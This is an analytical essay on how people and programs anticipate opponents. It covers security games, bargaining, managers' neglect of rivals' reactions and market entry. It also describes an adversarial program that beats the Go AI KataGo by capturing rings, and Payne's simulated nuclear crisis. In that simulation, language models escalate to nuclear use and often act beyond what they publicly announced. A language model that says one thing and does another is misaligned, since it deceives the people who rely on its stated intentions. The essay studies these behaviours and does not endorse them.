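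In an experiment, people played the attacker against MATCH and against the leading method that did use a behavioural model. That method assumed *quantal response*, under which people choose better targets more often but don't always choose the best. MATCH did better, even when the other method had a substantial amount of data to fit its model to.

Nguyen and colleagues (2013) defended modelling, arguing that the rival had used the wrong model. They kept the idea that people choose better targets more often, but had the attacker judge each target by adding up weighted scores for the chance of meeting a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for failure, rather than by calculating the average gain. They estimated the weights from people's choices.

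For example, suppose an attacker loses nothing by failing. One target has a reward of 8 and is guarded half the time, and another has a reward of 4 and is guarded a quarter of the time. The average gains are 4 and 3, so a rational attacker always picks the first. A model with invented weights of −8 for the chance of a guard and 0.5 for the reward scores both targets 0, so it predicts that people will split evenly between them. If the defender raises the chance of a guard at the first target to 60%, a rational attacker still prefers it, because its average gain is 3.2 and the second target's is 3. The weighted model predicts that only 31% of people will choose it.

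Nguyen and colleagues ran experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games in total. Their method significantly outperformed MATCH and improved versions of it. They also recruited security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than the online workers. Against the experts, their method still beat a defence that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage over MATCH was more limited.

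The two sets of results are compatible, because a robust method can beat a poor behavioural model and still lose to a better one. The experts' results suggest that a model fitted to one population may not work on another. This matters because a real defender will usually have plenty of data on volunteers and very little on attackers. Milind Tambe co-wrote both papers, so the dispute was between two approaches within overlapping research teams.

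In these experiments, the defender didn't face people who learned over a long contest. Kar and colleagues (2015) had participants return over several weeks to play repeated rounds against a defender that kept updating its model, with separate groups facing different models. They found that people's later choices depended on how their earlier attacks had gone. An attacker who failed at a target may avoid similar ones next time, and a model that treats every past attack as a sign of fixed preferences doesn't account for this.

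They also found that collecting more data in the early rounds didn't necessarily help, because people had seen too few kinds of target. If the defender always guards the richest areas heavily, no amount of data from those rounds will show how people would treat a rich area with few guards. Similarly, the history of Fort Knox doesn't show how thieves would act if it were lightly guarded.

Kar and colleagues therefore built a model, SHARP, that adjusts its forecast of each attack according to past successes and failures at similar targets. It also gives less weight to evidence from a narrow range of targets and accounts for people's errors in judging probabilities. SHARP protected its targets better than the competing models did. Because it combined several changes, its success doesn't show how much predicting adaptation helped.

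### Go programs that trained against themselves

A program that learns by playing against itself has an unusually good model of how it plays. KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, learned this way. When it looks ahead, it also assumes that its opponent will choose moves much as it would.

Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. When their attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so its model of the opponent was far better than KataGo's model of it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. It did not play Go well, though, and human amateurs could beat it easily. Like the best responses in poker, it did extremely well against the opponent it had prepared for and badly against others.

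Its main method was to tempt KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. People could learn this method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on hand-made positions containing the attack, put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a third on a different kind of neural network. Some programs resisted the attacks they had already faced. But new attackers trained against each program won roughly 80% to 90% of their games, mostly with variations on the ring.

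One explanation is that KataGo has a wrong model of its opponent. Few strong players would attempt such a plan, so KataGo spends little of its search on the moves that carry it out. A longer search should eventually cover those moves. Longer searches reduced the attacker's success but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that the wrong model isn't the whole problem.

The other explanation is that KataGo misjudges the position. Both players can see the whole Go board, and one side's win is the other's loss, so a program that could tell when a ring was in danger would not need to know who was attacking it. In the games Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo rated its win as almost certain until shortly before it lost the ring. Pelrine's success also supports this explanation. A human doesn't choose moves the way the attacking program does, so the weakness can't depend on one opponent's peculiar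 style.

Misjudgement is therefore the more likely immediate cause, but the programs may misjudge rings because they have faced a narrow range of opponents. A program that plays only itself rarely meets an opponent who tries to surround a ring, so it gets little practice at judging one. The failure of the defences fits this explanation, since training on known attacks seems to have taught the programs to recognise particular rings rather than apply a general rule.

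Letting KataGo use the attacker's network to predict the attacker's moves could help separate the explanations. If KataGo still lost, its opponent model would be very unlikely to be the cause. A win would be harder to interpret, because a search that followed the attacker's real plan might reach the capture, and KataGo would then detect the danger without having learned to judge the ring.

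## How well people and language models anticipate opponents

KataGo had little training against opponents who try to surround a ring, so its mistakes are understandable. People often fail to anticipate an opponent in much easier cases, where they know what the opponent wants and which moves are available. They may be unable to reason far enough ahead, may not think to try, or may judge, sometimes correctly, that a prediction isn't worth the effort.

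The remedy depends on why someone fails to anticipate an opponent. People who can't work out the opponent's reply need teaching, but a reminder is enough for those who just haven't thought about it. Neither will help much if someone has decided that working out the reply isn't worth the effort, though higher stakes or better information might.

### Bargaining over a shrinking sum

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) studies a bargaining game that takes three steps to solve. The first player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the second player refuses, the sum shrinks and the second player makes a proposal. If the first player refuses that, the sum shrinks again and the first player makes a final proposal. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) describes a version in which the sum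 is $5.00 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third.

The method for solving it, *backward induction*, starts at the end.

1. In the third round, the second player gets nothing by refusing, so the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25.
2. In the second round, the second player therefore has to offer the first player $1.25, and keeps the other $1.25.
3. In the first round, the first player has to offer $1.25, and keeps $3.75.

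A player who overlooks the third round would instead conclude that the second player can refuse the first offer and keep nearly all of the $2.50, so the first player must offer at least $2.50. That is also an equal split, so a generous offer could come from a sense of fairness or from not looking far enough ahead.

To tell these apart, Johnson and colleagues had some people bargain with computer players they knew would play the equilibrium. They also used a computer display to record which sums people looked at, in what order and for how long. As *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* explains, people faced new partners and different sums each time, which limited what they could learn from experience.

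People offered other people $2.11 on average and offered the computer players $1.84. After instruction in backward induction, they offered the computer players $1.22. Without instruction, they didn't look at the sums in the right order or for long enough to have worked backwards.

Replacing the human opponent with a computer therefore removed 27 cents of an 89-cent difference, and instruction removed the other 62. The 27 cents may reflect fear of rejection as well as fairness, because a person might turn down a low offer that a computer playing the equilibrium would accept. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness some of it.

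People learned the method quickly, so they were capable of using it. But the instruction both prompted them to look ahead and showed them how, so the experiment doesn't show whether they hadn't looked ahead before because they didn't know how or because they didn't think of it. A group told only to consider the last round first would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The small sums may also have discouraged careful thought. But *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures with much more at stake, using over 40 years of data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Its contestants take turns in a game with no hidden information, and could find the best strategy by working backwards. They have to do so in front of an audience, though, so high stakes don't guarantee careful thought.

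Someone who can work backwards still has to consider whether the opponent can. When trained and untrained people bargained with each other, Johnson and colleagues found that offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium offer of $1.25 and $2.11. Suppose a refusal would leave the first player with $1.25, and the other player is sure to accept $2.11. The first player then does better by offering $2.11 than $1.25 if the lower offer has more than about a 34% chance of being refused.

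### What managers consider before they act

Managers have more time to think than game-show contestants, and their rivals' reactions can matter a great deal. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) examined how often managers consider them.

In their first study, business students interviewed 101 managers about a recent price change or new product. The students, who didn't know the purpose of the study, asked what the managers had considered at the time and what they would ask themselves before making a similar move today. In the second study, 47 executives playing against one another in Markstrat3, a business simulation, listed the factors they would consider in three decisions. The table shows how many mentioned competitors at all, and how many mentioned how competitors might react.

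| Decision | Managers | Mentioned competitors | Mentioned future reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product, as remembered | 44 | 66% | 2% |
| Price change, as remembered | 57 | 74% | 5% |
| New product, if repeated today | 44 | 55% | 5% |
| Price change, if repeated today | 57 | 62% | 18% |
| Choice of market in the simulation | 47 | 81% | 4% |
| More advertising in the simulation | 47 | 75% | 0% |
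| Price cut in the simulation | 47 | 95% | 17% |

Most of the managers who mentioned competitors spoke only about past or current behaviour, so their model of the competition wasn't strategic. Competitors' actions certainly affected the results in the simulation, so the low figures from it can't mean that competitors didn't matter.

Managers evidently can think about reactions, since they did so more often for prices. The share who mentioned them rose from 5% for past price changes to 18% for future ones, or from about three managers to ten. Several said they regretted not having considered reactions the first time, which suggests that some had not thought of them. But the question was open-ended, so a manager may have considered a reaction without mentioning it.

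Montgomery and colleagues then showed the combined results to 96 other experienced managers, 30 of them experts in fields such as competitive intelligence, and asked for explanations. About 90% said factors inside the company were more important. 81% pointed to company culture, such as the need to justify decisions to colleagues, and 58% said uncertainty about competitors was impossible to resolve. Only 12% said information was hard to get, and 13% said it was hard to analyse. Only two people said competitors had little effect on one another.

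Montgomery and colleagues conclude that managers neglect reactions mainly because they expect little return from predicting them, not because predicting them costs too much. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The 96 managers were explaining a whole ranking of factors that already put internal ones first, so when they said internal factors were more important, they were partly repeating the ranking. The division between returns and costs is also debatable. A manager who says uncertainty is impossible to resolve may mean that resolving it would take too much work, and Montgomery and colleagues link this uncertainty to the cost of information.

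Even if managers do expect little return from predicting a rival's response, they may be wrong. Suppose a price cut would gain a company $100,000 if its rival did nothing and lose it $50,000 if the rival matched the cut. If there is a 60% chance that the rival will match it, the cut is still worth making because its expected gain is $10,000. A perfect prediction would let the company avoid the loss, so it is worth 60% of $50,000, or $30,000. If the chance is only 10%, the prediction is worth $5,000, and the company may reasonably decide not to make one.

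Managers have to estimate that chance from experience, and they may miss much of the evidence. Montgomery and colleagues cite a study by Clark and Montgomery (1996) in which managers playing a business simulation failed to notice 79% of their competitors' reactions, and their companies did worse as a result. A manager who noticed only 21% of reactions would think that a rival that matches 60% of price cuts matches about 13%, and would value the prediction at about $6,300 instead of $30,000. Given that estimate, the manager could reasonably decide not to predict, and would not learn from experience that the estimate was too low.

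In other markets, low expectations of a reaction may be accurate. Montgomery and colleagues also cite two studies that found the most common response to a competitor's move is no response.

### Entering a crowded market

People can also neglect competitors when deciding whether to compete. In the market-entry experiments described earlier, players differed only in how deeply they reasoned, but success in real markets also depends on skill, so a newcomer needs to predict how skilled the other newcomers will be.

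Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, found that when people volunteered for an experiment that rewarded skill, too many of them entered its simulated market. They call their explanation *reference group neglect*. As Collins describes it in *Overconfidence*, the volunteers seemed to forget that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled.

Suppose 100 people could enter a market, the best 20 do, and only the top 10 make money. Someone who ranks 15th is better than 85 of the 100 people but only 5 of the other 19 entrants. This person could judge their own ability perfectly and still lose money by comparing themselves with all 100 people instead of the other entrants.

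Excess entry isn't universal, however. Collins describes an experiment by Moore and others (2007) in which people entered too often when a market looked easy, but not often enough when it looked hard. In both cases, they focused too much on their own circumstances and too little on their competitors'. A market that is easy for one firm is probably easy for the others too, and the difficulty of a hard market will also hold competitors back. Simple overconfidence would have led people to enter both kinds of market too often.

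Avoiding this mistake doesn't require difficult reasoning. A person who thinks to ask "who else will be there?" can answer at least roughly, so a reminder to ask might help more than a lesson in game theory. But neither experiment tested a reminder.

### Knowing what the opponent thinks of you

Trying to anticipate an opponent can lead to trouble. *Modeling the Opponent Facilitates Adversarial Problem Solving* (Burns and Vollmeyer, 1998) retells the story of two German agents, code-named Snow and Biscuit, who set out on a British trawler in May 1940 to meet a German boat. Both secretly worked for Britain, but each came to believe that the other was loyal to Germany. Snow acted like a loyal German agent to protect himself, which confirmed Biscuit's fears. Biscuit locked him in a cabin and took the trawler back to England.

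Burns and Vollmeyer tested whether having a better model of the opponent helps a player win a simple zero-sum game. A Chooser and an Avoider each secretly pick 1, 2 or 3. If the numbers match, the Chooser wins that many points from the Avoider. If they differ, the Avoider wins one point from the Chooser. In equilibrium, each player picks 1 with probability 6/13, 2 with probability 4/13 and 3 with probability 3/13, and the Avoider wins an average of 1/13 of a point per round.

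In the experiment, 96 pairs of students played a game of 25 rounds, then a second game of 30 rounds against either the same person or a fixed sequence of numbers that they believed came from a person. In each pair, the researchers told one student that the opponent was the same as before and the other that it was different, so only one had correct information. The table shows the Avoider's average score relative to the Chooser's in the second game, adjusted for the first.

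| Actual opponent | Avoider told "same" | Avoider told "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 3.25 | −2.75 |
| Fixed sequence | 1.67 | 5.13 |

Avoiders averaged 4.19 when they had the correct information and −0.54 when the Chooser had it. The difference was statistically significant and a little under half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. It combines the benefit of using a good model with the harm of using a bad one. In the second row, the better-informed player had no earlier experience of this opponent and did better by not relying on a model of someone else. Neither row's difference would be statistically significant by itself.

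The students also rated themselves and their opponents on ten scales, such as foolish to wise, and guessed how their opponents had rated both players. Students who were better than their opponents at guessing how the other player had rated them tended to score better in the second game, with a correlation of 0.35 across 46 pairs. Being better at guessing the opponent's self-ratings made no detectable difference.

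These ratings measured general impressions rather than predictions of the next number. The students gave the ratings after playing, so winning might have helped them guess what the loser thought. Burns and Vollmeyer point out that the correlation was weaker and not significant among students who had played the fixed sequence, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

The students playing as Avoiders also missed a simpler opportunity. Choosers picked each number about a third of the time, instead of favouring 1 as the equilibrium requires. An Avoider who noticed this could have picked 1 every time and gained about a third of a point per round, over four times the equilibrium gain, until the Chooser caught on. The Avoiders had a written record of every choice, but on average they stayed close to the equilibrium proportions.

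### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Language models can state a prediction before every move, which makes it easier to check what they expect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

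Every turn had three phases.

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action, with a level of confidence and reasons.
3. It announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately. These could differ. It also had to explain any difference between its forecast and its action.

Both sides then acted at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions, not the scores. The table shows the average distance between forecast and actual action in games without a deadline, and each model's wins and losses against the other two.

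| Model | Average forecast error, no deadline | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Payne considers the models generally accurate, but these averages are hard to interpret without a simple rule for comparison. Suppose an opponent stays at 175 for 17 turns and jumps to 725 on the 18th. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last move will be exactly right on 16 of its 17 forecasts, with an average error of about 32 points, but it will miss the attack. The models also faced different opponents, so their errors don't rank their skill fairly.

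The most serious errors came in games with deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 hadn't followed through on a nuclear threat, so Claude suggested that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

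GPT-5.2's restraint was good evidence of what it would do while it had time to recover, but not when it was about to lose. A planner working backwards from the deadline would have asked what a losing opponent could still gain by waiting. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of the scenarios may have contributed to the change in its behaviour.

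Payne also describes a third game as a dramatic failure of prediction, but it is a less clear example. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", then predicted a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning. The simulation sometimes randomly replaces an action with a more extreme one, and here it turned the warning into all-out nuclear war, which ended the game. Gemini's forecast was therefore much closer to GPT-5.2's choice than to the outcome.

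Announcements did not reliably predict actions either. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but at higher levels of escalation most of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne calls that projection, because GPT-5.2 seemed not to consider that Claude might be exceeding its announcements on purpose.

### Whether the forecasts changed the moves

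Accurate forecasts didn't ensure good play. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average forecast error was only 12 points larger than Claude's, but GPT-5.2 lost all four of those games. Its forecasts tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, by 43 points on average, which may have made it more restrained.

The models sometimes referred to their forecasts when explaining their moves. Claude, for example, wrote that it was escalating well above the action it expected from its opponent because its military position was catastrophic. That explanation compares the move with the forecast, but a model could write the same words after choosing the move for other reasons. In another turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and then escalated sharply.

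A more direct test would be to replay a turn, changing only the forecast from restraint to attack, and see whether the move changed. Replaying games without the forecasting phase would show whether making a forecast affects play at all. It would also show whether the models look ahead without being asked, which Payne's procedure can't show because it requires a forecast every turn.

The forecasts also weren't fully strategic, because each model predicted only one action by its opponent rather than how the opponent would respond to each move the model might make.

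Other studies that Payne summarises also suggest that language models may describe an opponent without adapting to it. In a 2025 study, Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models' written explanations covered the opponent's strategy and how long the game might last, but OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative among hostile opponents, with disastrous results. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not meaningfully distinguish between opponents with different characteristics.

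Results like these can become outdated quickly, since newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider set of decisions, including proliferation and arms control. But it evaluates models' tendencies, such as a tendency to escalate, rather than their ability to predict what a rival will do.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply outside a game. In Payne's simulation, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne notes that the rate of nuclear use was remarkably high by historical standards. The models might be less averse to nuclear war than human leaders are, or they might be playing to win a game that has no real deaths or later consequences. The simulation can't distinguish these possibilities. A government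 using a model for advice would also have people deciding whether to follow it.

The forecasts have a similar limitation, because every opponent was a language model. Models trained on much of the same text may predict one another unusually well, or may fail to predict the same things. Measuring how well they anticipate people would require testing them on people's choices, including choices made in response to the models' own moves.
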